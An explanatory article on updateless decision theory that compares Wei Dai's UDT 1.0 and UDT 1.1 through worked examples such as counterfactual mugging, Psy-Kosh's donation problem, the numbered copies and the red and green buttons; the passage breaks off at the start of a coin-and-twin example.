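# Updateless decision theory: choosing the best act or the best policy

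## What does it mean to decide without updating?

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent should act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act before it observed anything. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and revised it the following year. In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent picks the best act for the situation it is in, while in the revised version, UDT 1.1, it picks the best plan covering every situation it might have met, then carries out the part that applies. Agents following the two versions act the same way in most problems, but not all. Dai made the change to repair a fault, but some later theorists have found reasons to go back to the older version.

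### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected utility. A utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 100 to him, the effort of studying lowers his utility by 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, compared with 40 for not studying. Because studying changes his chance of passing, he would be wrong to argue that the effort is wasted whether he passes or fails.

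An agent's prior is its set of probabilities before it takes any observation into account. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced UDT, describes an urn holding five red balls and five white ones. The agent's prior probability that the second ball drawn will be red is 1/2. An observation is everything the agent has to go on when it chooses. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts memory as part of it, so "the first ball was red" belongs to the observation even if the agent saw that ball an hour ago. Updating means revising the prior to account for the observation. Once the agent has seen a red ball drawn first, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so it updates its probability that the second will be red from 1/2 to 4/9.

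An agent ordinarily makes a decision by starting with a prior, updating it, and choosing the act with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities, as the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil explains in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). An updateless agent skips the update and computes expected utilities from the prior.

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might receive. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, leave it at home if the forecast is dry" is one policy. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four possible policies. An instance is one occurrence of the agent's decision procedure. A chess program that runs on two computers has two instances, and a third if an opponent runs a copy to find out what it would play.

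Causal and evidential decision theory are the most common accounts of how acts and probabilities are related. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, while one that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it would be evidence for, including things the agent cannot influence.

The standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Causal decision theory favours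 two boxes by exactly $1,000, because the agent's choice cannot change a prediction already made. An updateless agent takes one box because it would have wanted to commit to that before the predictor made its prediction.

### Counterfactual mugging

An updateless agent and an EDT agent act differently in a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. In the version that Demski and his co-authors use, Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

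Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a commitment to refuse is worth $0. After the request, an agent that updates gives heads a probability of 1, so it values paying at −$10 and refusing at $0. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse. The updateless agent still gives each side of the coin its prior probability of 0.5, so it values paying at $45 and pays.

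Nesov's stakes were higher ($100 against $10,000, which gives paying an expected value of $4,950 before the toss), and he ruled out two ordinary reasons to pay. The deal never repeats, so the agent cannot pay for the sake of its reputation. The agent also learns of the game only after the coin has landed, too late to sign a contract with a third party under which it would forfeit $1,000 if it refused.

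Dai's post includes a short program that shows the problem's structure. If the coin lands heads, the program calls the agent's decision procedure with the input "heads". Otherwise, it calls Omega's predictor, which works out what the same procedure returns for that input. Both branches therefore depend on the same output.

In the umbrella example, the expected utility of a policy is the sum of two terms, one for a forecast of rain and one for a dry forecast. What the agent does after a forecast of rain changes only the rain term. Updating on that forecast drops the dry term and rescales the rain term, so the best act stays the same. In counterfactual mugging, however, the act changes both terms, and an agent that has dropped the tails term no longer counts the $100. This is why the two ways of choosing yield identical policies in normal problems but may differ in problems like Newcomb's,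 as Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* states.

It also follows that an updateless agent still uses evidence. In Dai's example, the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from the urn and is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to answer with the share of red balls among those that remain. After a red first ball, that is 4/9, the same answer an updating agent would give.

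Intuitions differ about whether the agent should pay, and they change with how the problem is described. According to LessWrong's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most people say yes if they imagine Omega as a regular part of the world that often makes such offers. That framing may persuade people partly because it involves repeated offers, which Nesov had ruled out.

A more principled case for refusing borrows from the debate over Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of CDT can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still hold that taking one box is irrational. Someone could likewise say that it would have been wise yesterday to become disposed to pay, but that it is foolish to hand over $10 today. The defender of UDT answers that this agent had no earlier chance to prepare, and that Omega considered only how the agent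 decides when asked for the money. Demski and his co-authors suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarianism across one's possible selves: the self in the heads world gives up $10 so that the self in the tails world can have $100. The disagreement is then over whether an agent that knows the tails world did not come about still has reason to care what happens there, which no calculation can settle.

Another difficulty is that the best policy depends on how likely the agent initially thought it was to meet Omega rather than some other being. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, which pays only those who would have refused Omega. Another reader calculated when paying Omega would still be the better policy. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, with the $10 request and $100 reward as before and a prize of $100 from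 No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 100*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An updateless agent cannot discount No-mega because Omega is the one who turned up, since it decides using the probabilities it had before learning which being it would meet.

### Dynamic inconsistency

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would have promised to pay but then refuses. The test in LessWrong's overview of UDT is to offer the agent a chance to commit early and see whether it ever strictly prefers a choice other than the one it would make in the moment. An EDT agent fails this test because before the toss it would give up to $45 for a contract that forces it to pay, and after the toss it would want to get out of the contract.

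With a CDT agent, the disagreement can start earlier. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running the scan as a simulation. Before the scan, the CDT agent would commit to pay, because its commitment causes the simulated agent to pay too. After the scan, the agent would refuse even if the coin hadn't landed yet, because nothing it does then can affect the simulation. All of this assumes that the agent is sure it is not itself the simulation. If it gives some probability to being the simulation, then its paying might earn the $100, and CDT and EDT agents can both pay.

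An agent can change its plan without being inconsistent in this sense. Someone who wasn't planning to take an umbrella, but takes one after hearing a forecast of rain, has done what they would have planned for that forecast. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* describes an inconsistent agent as one that thinks it should do a certain thing if events turn out a certain way, then does something else when they do.

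Economists and philosophers know this kind of preference reversal mainly from cases of impatience. Someone who discounts the future hyperbolically may value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but clearly prefer the $200 when both payments are a year further away, because the extra week then hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence as each chance to save comes near. In these cases the agent's valuations shift with time, and discounting at a constant rate would prevent the reversal. In counterfactual mugging, the agent values a dollar the same way throughout and only its information changes. Everything it learns is true, so weakness of will cannot explain the reversal.

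### Where the idea came from

A comment under Nesov's post cites an earlier, similar problem from a writer named Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. Dai's post followed Nesov's on 13 August 2009. Yudkowsky had been talking for some time about an unpublished "timeless decision theory". Dai saw little hope of its appearing soon, so he tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. Arbital credits Dai and Nesov jointly with inventing updateless decision theory.

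Dai asked his readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to an input that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm looks for every place where the world runs that code on that input, and picks the single output for that input with the best consequences across all of those places. In a follow-up post of 19 February 2010, Dai reported that this can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. He gave an example with two numbered copies of one agent, and had the agent choose its whole policy instead of a single output.

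Dai had come close to the difficulty years before. In his message *SSA and game theory* (2002), he noted that two copies of one person, with the same preferences, still need game theory when their decisions interact. Although game theory is mostly about people who want different things, the copies need it because shared preferences do not guarantee a good joint result, as a small example shows.

### Equilibria and fixed points

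Two housemates share one spare key. One hides it in the evening, and the other comes home in the morning and has time to search only one place. They cannot talk in between. The porch is convenient and the shed is at the far end of the garden, so both housemates value finding the key on the porch at 3, finding it in the shed at 1, and a failed search at 0.

| | Look on the porch | Look in the shed |
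|---|---|---|
| **Hide on the porch** | 3 | 0 |
| **Hide in the shed** | 0 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single chooser gains by changing only their own. Hiding the key on the porch and looking there is one equilibrium, and hiding it in the shed and looking there is another. In the shed equilibrium, if either housemate alone switches to the porch, the payoff falls from 1 to 0. Both would prefer the porch equilibrium, but neither can reach it alone. Each housemate's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If the one who hides the key gives probability *q* to a search of the porch, the expected payoff is 3*q* for hiding it there and 1 − *q* for hiding it in the shed, so the porch is better only if *q* is above 1/4.

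Now suppose one forgetful person does both jobs. She hides the key in the evening and has forgotten where by morning. Her policy names a place for each of her two observations (evening with the key in hand, morning without it). A policy is a fixed point if the agent has no reason to change it at any one observation, given that she expects to follow the rest of it. Choosing the shed both times is a fixed point. Choosing the porch both times is also a fixed point, and it is worth three times as much.

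Her problem does not depend on updating. There is no coin, both occasions are certain to come, and she learns nothing about where the key is from finding herself locked out. She has to decide whether to choose tonight's place by guessing tomorrow's or to choose both at once. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent acts at only one observation, Omega's request, so choosing an act and choosing a policy are equivalent, and what the agent does depends on whether it updates. Agents that follow UDT 1.0 or UDT 1.1 do not update, so both pay Omega. With the key, the UDT 1.1 agent chooses the porch for evening and morning together, while the UDT 1.0 agent chooses a place only for the current occasion and has to form some expectation about the other.

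## How do UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 compute a choice, and when do they agree?

Dai's setup of the calculation requires a UDT 1.0 agent to form an expectation about its other choices. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program, S, that receives an observation X as input and returns an act Y as output. Dai wanted to know how someone should write S, so he began with the consequences of S returning Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

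### Dai's machinery

The most direct consequence is that any program that calls S with input X receives Y. An agent that knows something about such a program can trace how the rest of the program's run would differ between Y and Z. Other consequences follow by logic. For example, if a program contains a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S, the agent's choice also determines what S′ returns, even though S′ never calls S. The match can also be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs. Omega's predictor in counterfactual mugging is related to the agent in this way.

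Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program it is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3, ... An execution history is the full record of one program's run. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible list of histories, one per program. When the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, as is often the case, it needs only a weight for each program and a utility for each history. Counterfactual mugging has one program for heads and one for tails, each with a weight of 0.5. Dai suggested making the list as broad as possible by default, even including every mathematical structure, because no one can rule out that all of them physically exist.

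No agent can deduce everything that follows from its output. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible lists of histories given each output. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. Dai did not say how the subroutine works, and he regarded reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, along with translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Later proof-based versions of UDT replace the intuition with a search for proofs.

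McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, lists exactly what someone has to specify, besides the programs themselves, to define a UDT 1.0 algorithm.

| Object | What it is | In counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs X | Everything the algorithm might receive | The request after heads |
| Outputs Y | Everything it might return | Pay, refuse |
| Lists of histories E | One possible history for each program | What the agent gains or loses after heads, and after tails |
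| Utility function U | A number for each list of histories | Half the gain after heads plus half the gain after tails |
| Mathematical intuition M | A probability for each list, given an input and an output | How likely Omega's prediction is to match the act |

For each pair of input and output, the probabilities in M must add up to 1. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is then:

EU(Y) = sum over all E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

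Suppose that under M, Omega predicts correctly with probability *r*, whichever act the agent chooses. If the agent pays $10 and Omega foresees it, the gains are −$10 after heads and $100 after tails, for a utility of 45. If Omega gets it wrong, the gains are −$10 and $0, for a utility of −5. Paying is therefore worth 45*r* − 5(1 − *r*), or 50*r* − 5. Refusing is worth 50(1 − *r*), because a refuser collects the $100 only when Omega makes a mistake. Paying is better if *r* is above 0.55. If Omega's prediction is instead independent of the agent's act under M, paying loses $5 on average, so the agent refuses. Two agents who follow the same rule can therefore act differently because their mathematical intuitions differ, and neither Dai nor McAllister says which intuition is correct.

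The input X appears in M only as part of the supposition "the algorithm returns Y on X". The rule is updateless because the agent does not treat X as evidence about which world it is in. As Dai noted, the agent can still ignore a program that never calls S with X and does not otherwise depend on S's output. Such a program adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it does not affect the choice.

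For UDT 1.1, McAllister adds a set of mappings from inputs to outputs, which are the agent's possible policies. M now gives the probability of each list of histories, supposing that the algorithm implements a whole mapping *f*. The algorithm finds the mapping with the highest expected utility before it uses the input X, then looks up that mapping's output for X. If it stores the mapping, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

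Dai's first post already contained something close to this. In the urn example, he suggested that the agent could approximate the right predictions by generating random functions from past draws to predictions, averaging each one's score, and keeping the best. This procedure searches over policies, although the rule in the same post optimises one output at a time. Dai later acknowledged that he had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy.

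### The two rules in terms of a prior

Demski and colleagues write the rules more compactly. Let u be the agent's utility, E an expected value under the prior, π a policy, and π* the policy the agent actually follows. The vertical bar means "given that", and argmax means the option that makes the expression after it largest.

UDT 1.0: π*(o) = argmax over acts a of E[u | π*(o) = a]

UDT 1.1: π* = argmax over policies π of E[u | π* = π]

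When a UDT 1.0 agent observes *o*, it supposes in turn that its procedure responds to *o* with each available act, and compares how well things would go. An EDT agent would make the same comparison but would also condition on *o* having occurred. The prior in these formulas covers both the weights on the world programs and the probabilities supplied by mathematical intuition, which Dai kept separate.

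The formulas also settle something that McAllister left open, namely how to evaluate "if the algorithm were to return Y". They use ordinary conditional probability, as EDT does. Supposing an act is therefore like learning of it, and it can change the agent's beliefs about anything the act is evidence for, including what the agent does at other observations. Splitting the UDT 1.0 expectation by policy shows where those beliefs come in:

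E[u | π*(o) = a] = sum over policies π that give a at o of P(π* = π | π*(o) = a) × E[u | π* = π]

A UDT 1.0 agent values an act by averaging the values of all the policies that contain the act, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to be following each one. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies directly. In the spare key example, the value of 3*q* for hiding the key on the porch is the weighted average of one policy worth 3 and another worth 0.

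Both formulas define π* in terms of itself, which looks circular. On the right-hand side, π* is the agent's name for its policy, so "π*(o) = a" means "I do *a* when I observe *o*". If the agent already knew it would do something else, supposing this would give it a contradiction, so the rules require it not to know the details of its policy before it has done the calculation. Demski and colleagues point out that quines can resolve the circularity. A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and the same technique lets a program reason about its own code without being given a copy as input.

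The agent supposes particular acts, and the formulas compare the value of paying with the value of refusing. This matters because "I pay" and "I do whatever turns out to be best" may describe the same behaviour, but an agent that has not finished its calculation does not know this and can assign them different expected utilities. An agent's beliefs about "whatever turns out to be best" matter in the theorems on self-modification.

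A policy assigns one act to each observation, so supposing that π*(o) = a in the UDT 1.0 formula means supposing that every instance of the agent observing *o* does *a*. Demski and colleagues consider an agent that has to press a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and has to choose again. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If the agent cannot tell the two occasions apart, UDT 1.0 compares only $10 for green with $5 for red, so it picks green whatever its prior. If the agent is told which attempt it is on, green is no longer guaranteed, because the agent then has two different observations and needs a belief about its other press.

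### When the best acts make up the best policy

The two rules can agree even when there are two possible observations, as in the umbrella example. Suppose the prior probability of a rain forecast is 0.4. After a rain forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 6 and leaving it is worth 1. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 9. The table gives the two terms of each policy's expected utility.

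| Policy | Rain term | Dry term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 2.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Never take it | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

A UDT 1.1 agent follows the policy valued at 7.8 in the last column. A UDT 1.0 agent that has heard a forecast of rain values taking the umbrella at 2.4 plus whatever it expects from the dry term, and leaving it at 0.4 plus the same amount. Taking it is therefore worth 2 more, whatever the agent expects to do after a dry forecast. By the same reasoning, it leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is dry.

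The same argument works for any number of observations. Suppose the expected utility of every policy has the form:

E[u | π* = π] = v₁(π(o₁)) + v₂(π(o₂)) + … + vₙ(π(oₙ))

Each term depends only on the act at its own observation, so a policy maximizes the total exactly when it maximizes every term. Choosing the best act for each observation separately therefore gives the best policy.

To find those acts, a UDT 1.0 agent also needs a suitable prior over its own choices. When it supposes that it does *a* at o₁, it adds v₁(a) to what it expects from all the other terms. That expectation is the same for every act at o₁ if the agent thinks its choices at different observations are independent, or if it is already certain what it does elsewhere. But suppose the umbrella agent is convinced that it does the same thing whatever the forecast. When the forecast is dry, it values taking the umbrella at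 6.6 and leaving it at 5.8, because it considers only the policies "always" and "never". It therefore takes the umbrella under both forecasts, which makes its belief about itself true, and it gets 6.6 when it could have got 7.8. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem because it ignores how likely the agent is to follow each policy.

A payoff that is a sum of separate terms is sufficient for UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 to agree, but not necessary. For example, an agent might name 1 or 2 at each of two observations and receive the product of the two numbers. Naming 2 instead of 1 gains it 1 or 2 depending on its other answer, so the payoff is not a sum of separate terms, but 2 is the better answer in either case. An agent that treats its two choices as independent will therefore say 2 both times under UDT 1.0, which is also the best policy. Demski and colleagues use a condition of this kind in one of their theorems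 on self-modification, which requires that the agent not expect information about its act at one observation to change which act is best at another.

Whether UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agree with each other is a different matter from whether either of them agrees with an agent that updates. To see when an updateless agent acts as if it had updated, Demski and colleagues divide the expected utility of a supposition φ, such as "I do *a* at o₁", into branches, one for each possible observation:

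E[u | φ] = sum over o of P(o | φ) × E[u | φ, o]

If φ hardly affects either how probable each observation is or how well things go in the branches other than o₁, those other branches contribute the same amount whichever act the agent considers, so the agent ranks its acts just as it would after updating on o₁. This condition holds in the umbrella problem but not in counterfactual mugging, though UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 still agree with each other in both.

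### Counterfactual mugging with sample flips

Demski and colleagues devised a variant that separates the two kinds of agreement more clearly. Omega uses a biased coin, and the agent initially considers every degree of bias equally likely. Before the flip that counts, Omega flips the coin several times in front of the agent, so the agent can estimate the bias. The stakes are still $10 and $100. The variant has two versions, which differ in how Omega decides whether to pay after tails.

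In version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done after heads, given the same sample flips that it actually saw. Let *e* be a possible run of sample flips, P(e) its prior probability, and h(e) the probability of heads on the final flip after seeing it. Let x(e) be 1 if the agent's policy is to pay after *e* and 0 if its policy is to refuse. The expected payoff of a policy is:

sum over e of P(e) × x(e) × [100 × (1 − h(e)) − 10 × h(e)]

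The expression in brackets simplifies to 100 − 110 × h(e), which is positive if h(e) is below 10/11. Each run of sample flips has its own term in the sum, and that term depends only on the act chosen after that run. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore maximises the whole sum by paying exactly when h(e) is below 10/11. A UDT 1.0 agent that has seen a particular run compares paying and refusing using that run's term, and so reaches the same threshold, provided it does not take its answer as evidence about its answers after other runs.

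In version B, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would hand over the $10, counting all the sample flips it might have seen. The prior probability of tails on the final flip is 1/2, so the expected payoff is:

sum over e of P(e) × x(e) × [50 − 10 × h(e)]

Since h(e) cannot be more than 1, the expression in brackets is always at least 40. Every term favours paying, so under the same condition the agent pays under both rules, regardless of what it has seen. The payoff still separates into terms even though Omega adds up the agent's behaviour across many observations, because each run for which the agent would pay raises Omega's chance of paying by a fixed amount.

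After *n* sample flips with *k* heads, an agent that started with every bias equally likely gives the next flip a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of landing heads. With ten sample flips, the expressions in brackets take these values:

| Heads in ten sample flips | Probability of heads on the final flip | Value of paying, version A | Value of paying, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/12 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
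| 8 | 9/12 | $17.50 | $42.50 |
| 9 | 10/12 | $8.33 | $41.67 |
| 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |

In version A the agent refuses only after ten heads out of ten. With nine sample flips or fewer, no result could make refusing strictly better. Demski and colleagues say that in version B the agent treats the final flip as if the coin were fair, which correctly describes its behavior. The sum shows that the evidence still affects the cost of paying, since Omega is more likely to ask for the money after a run of heads, but the effect is never large enough to change the agent's choice.

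An EDT agent would refuse in both versions, as it does in the original problem. The updateless agent in version A uses the sample flips to estimate the bias but does not update on the final flip. According to Demski and colleagues, a UDT agent takes a piece of information into account as an updating agent would if and only if Omega's reasoning also takes it into account.

They worked out both versions for UDT 1.1 only, but the sums show that UDT 1.0 gives the same answers. With a small change to version B, the two would no longer agree. Suppose Omega paid only those agents who would hand over the $10 after every possible run of sample flips. Always paying would still be worth $45, so a UDT 1.1 agent would do it. But a UDT 1.0 agent that was sure it would refuse after ten heads would expect no reward for paying after any other run, so it would refuse after those runs too.

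### Psy-Kosh's donation problem

Counterfactual mugging relies on a near-perfect predictor, which can make it seem that updating goes wrong only in exotic circumstances. A problem named after the LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh needs nothing more than a coin and a charity. Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider", and if it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether they are a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser donates money as follows:

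| | Coin lands heads (one decider) | Coin lands tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose nay, because it guarantees a $700 donation, while yea has an expected donation of 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550. One of them then learns that she is a decider. She had a 90% chance of becoming one if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, so she correctly concludes that tails has probability 0.9. If she assumes that all the deciders reason alike and give the same answer, yea now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. That is more than $700, so she says yea. The other deciders do the same, and the charity receives $550 on average.

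Suppose all ten people use the same decision procedure. They then share one policy, and the only observation on which anyone acts is "I am a decider." Under the prior, the expected donation is $550 if the procedure returns yea for this observation and $700 if it returns nay, so UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agents both say nay. UDT 1.0 meets the requirement that nine people give the same answer because all nine have the same observation. Updating accounts for the whole difference between $550 and $910.

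The decider's probability of 0.9 is correct, so something else must be wrong with her calculation. She may be claiming too much credit. If the coin landed tails, nine deciders together bring about the $1,000, but each counts all of it as the result of her own choice. If she counts only her share, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Nay is worth more, in the same ratio as $700 to $550. Sharing the credit exactly cancels the effect of updating because there are nine times as many deciders in the tails case.

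The mistake also depends on her assuming that everyone's answer will change with hers. If she updates but assumes the others will say nay whatever she does, she keeps to the plan, because switching to yea is worth only $10. It produces $100 if she is the sole decider and nothing if she is one of nine. If she assumes the others will say yea whatever she does, yea is worth $910 to her and nay only $70. So an agent that updates and holds the others' answers fixed can justify either answer, depending on what it expects them to say.

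An updateless agent still acts on the 0.9 when payoffs add up across deciders, but not when nine people jointly produce one donation. Suppose the organiser also paid each decider $1 for guessing the coin correctly, and the agent cared about the total paid out. The policy of guessing tails would earn 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 on average, and guessing heads would earn 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. The agent would therefore guess tails, and it would accept bets of this kind at odds of up to nine to one.

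The agreement between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 depends on all the deciders observing the same thing. If each of them could also see a room number, the policy would have to cover ten observations instead of one. If a UDT 1.0 agent in room 4 were sure that the people in the other rooms would say yea, it would say yea too. Even without updating, it would calculate that the cases in which it is a decider contribute $455 to the expected donation if it says yea and $35 if it says nay. A UDT 1.1 agent in the same room would still say nay.

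## In which problems does choosing act by act go wrong?

The problem that led Dai to revise his theory resembles the donation problem with room numbers, but it has only two observations.

### The two numbered copies

Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied. One copy has the number 1, the other has the number 2, and each knows its own number. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each receives $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. The copies share their source code and preferences, so neither has any reason to cheat.

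A person might solve this quickly. One reader of Dai's post matched A with 1 and B with 2, as in the alphabet, and trusted the other copy to do the same. Dai replied that he was asking whether an algorithm built for every decision problem could find the answer from logical correlation alone, not whether the problem was hard for a person. Two choices are logically correlated when they are linked because the same or a similar computation produces both.

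S(1) is the act that the agent's procedure returns when the agent observes the number 1, and S(2) is the act it returns when the agent observes 2. A UDT 1.0 agent that observes 1 has to work out what would follow from S(1) = A. The payoff depends on what both copies do, so the agent needs to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2).

Suppose copy 1 concludes that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. A and B are interchangeable in the problem, so S(1) = B must also imply S(2) = B. The copies then make the same choice whatever copy 1 does, so both options are worth $0. Copy 1 might pick A because it comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A.

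Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. Then S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and both options are worth $10. Copy 1 is indifferent, so it might as well pick A. But copy 2 is also indifferent after observing its own number, and it picks A too, so both copies get nothing instead of the $10 they expected.

Less extreme beliefs do not help if the prior treats the two numbers alike. For example, an agent might assign probability 0.4 to both copies choosing A, 0.2 to both choosing B, and 0.2 to each of the two policies on which they differ. If copy 1 supposes that it chooses A, the probability that copy 2 differs is 0.2/0.6, so A is worth about $3.33. If it supposes that it chooses B, the probability is 0.2/0.4, so B is worth $5. Copy 1 therefore chooses B, and copy 2 does the same calculation with the numbers swapped and also chooses B.

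A lopsided prior can produce the right result. If the agent thinks copy 1 has a 60% chance of choosing A and copy 2 independently has a 60% chance of choosing B, then copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $4, while copy 2 values B at $6 and A at $4. They choose different options and each receives $10. The UDT 1.0 rule doesn't guarantee such a prior, and Dai's readers disputed whether better reasoning about copies would lead to one.

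A UDT 1.1 agent puts its number aside and compares all four policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |

AB and BA tie for best, so the agent also needs a rule for breaking ties. Suppose it takes whichever policy comes first alphabetically, which is AB. It looks up the act for its own number only after choosing the policy. Copy 1 chooses A. Copy 2 makes the same comparison, breaks the tie the same way, and chooses B.

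If a UDT 1.0 agent also broke ties alphabetically, it would be ranking individual acts, so both copies would choose A. The UDT 1.1 agent ranks policies, and each of the two best policies gives the copies different acts.

This solution works only because the copies see different numbers. If both had the same observation, any policy would give them the same act, and UDT 1.1 could do no better than UDT 1.0. If each copy could toss its own independent coin, they would choose different acts half the time and average $5 each. With the numbers, they can choose different acts every time and are certain to get $10 each, just as a traffic light coordinates two drivers by showing red to one and green to the other.

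Dai concluded from the example that logical correlation may not be enough to produce good outcomes between agents with different source code and different preferences, since it can fail even when an agent is only trying to coordinate with itself.

### The red and green buttons

In the button problem that Demski and colleagues use, an agent presses a green or red button on each of two tries. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. The agent forgets its first press but remembers these rules. Pressing green both times is strictly the best policy, but a UDT 1.0 agent that knows which try it is on can still fail to follow it.

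Let *q* be the probability the agent assigns to its pressing red on the other try, and suppose it does not treat its present press as evidence about the other one. Pressing red is then worth 5*q* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so red is better if *q* is above 2/3.

| Probability of red on the other try | Value of red | Value of green | The agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1.25 | $7.50 | Green |
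| 0.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 | Green |
| 0.75 | $3.75 | $2.50 | Red |
| 1.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | Red |

An agent that starts with *q* = 0.75 on both tries presses red the first time because it expects to press red the second time. On the second try, it presses red because it thinks it probably pressed red before. It is right both times, so finding out afterwards what it had done would give it no reason to lower *q*, and if it played again it would have some reason to raise it. More evidence about its own behaviour therefore does not lead the agent to the $10. It never sees what would have happened if it had been the kind of agent that presses green.

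The agent's arithmetic is also correct. If it will press red on the other try, pressing green on this one turns $5 into nothing. The loss comes from treating the other press as something to predict, when the agent's own procedure decides that press too.

A larger prize for two greens makes the agent less likely to press red, but does not rule it out. If two greens paid $100, red would be better only if *q* were above 100/105, or about 0.95. An agent that was certain of pressing red on the other try would still press red, however large the prize. More tries have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent had to press the same button eleven times to win either prize, and it thought each of the other ten presses had an independent probability *q* of being red. Red would be worth 5*q*¹⁰ and green 10(1 − *q*)¹⁰, so red would be better if *q* were above about 0.517, even though the prize for green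 is twice as large.

The agent gets stuck on two reds only because changing one press alone lowers its payoff. If one red and one green paid $6 instead of nothing, an agent sure of pressing red on the other try would press green on this one, since $6 is more than the $5 for two reds. Its expectation of pressing red on both tries would then no longer be self-confirming.

The trap also disappears if the agent cannot tell the tries apart, because *q* then does not affect the comparison. Telling the agent which try it is on gives it true but unneeded information that makes it possible to lose $5. Dai's numbered copies, by contrast, need different observations because they have to do different things.

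Keeping its memory would also help the agent because it would know on the second try which button it had to match. If it could foresee on the first try that it would match whatever it pressed, it would choose green for $10 over red for $5.

### The coin and the counterfactual twin

An agent that acts only once can face the same difficulty. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the simulated choice differs from the real one, the agent gets nothing.

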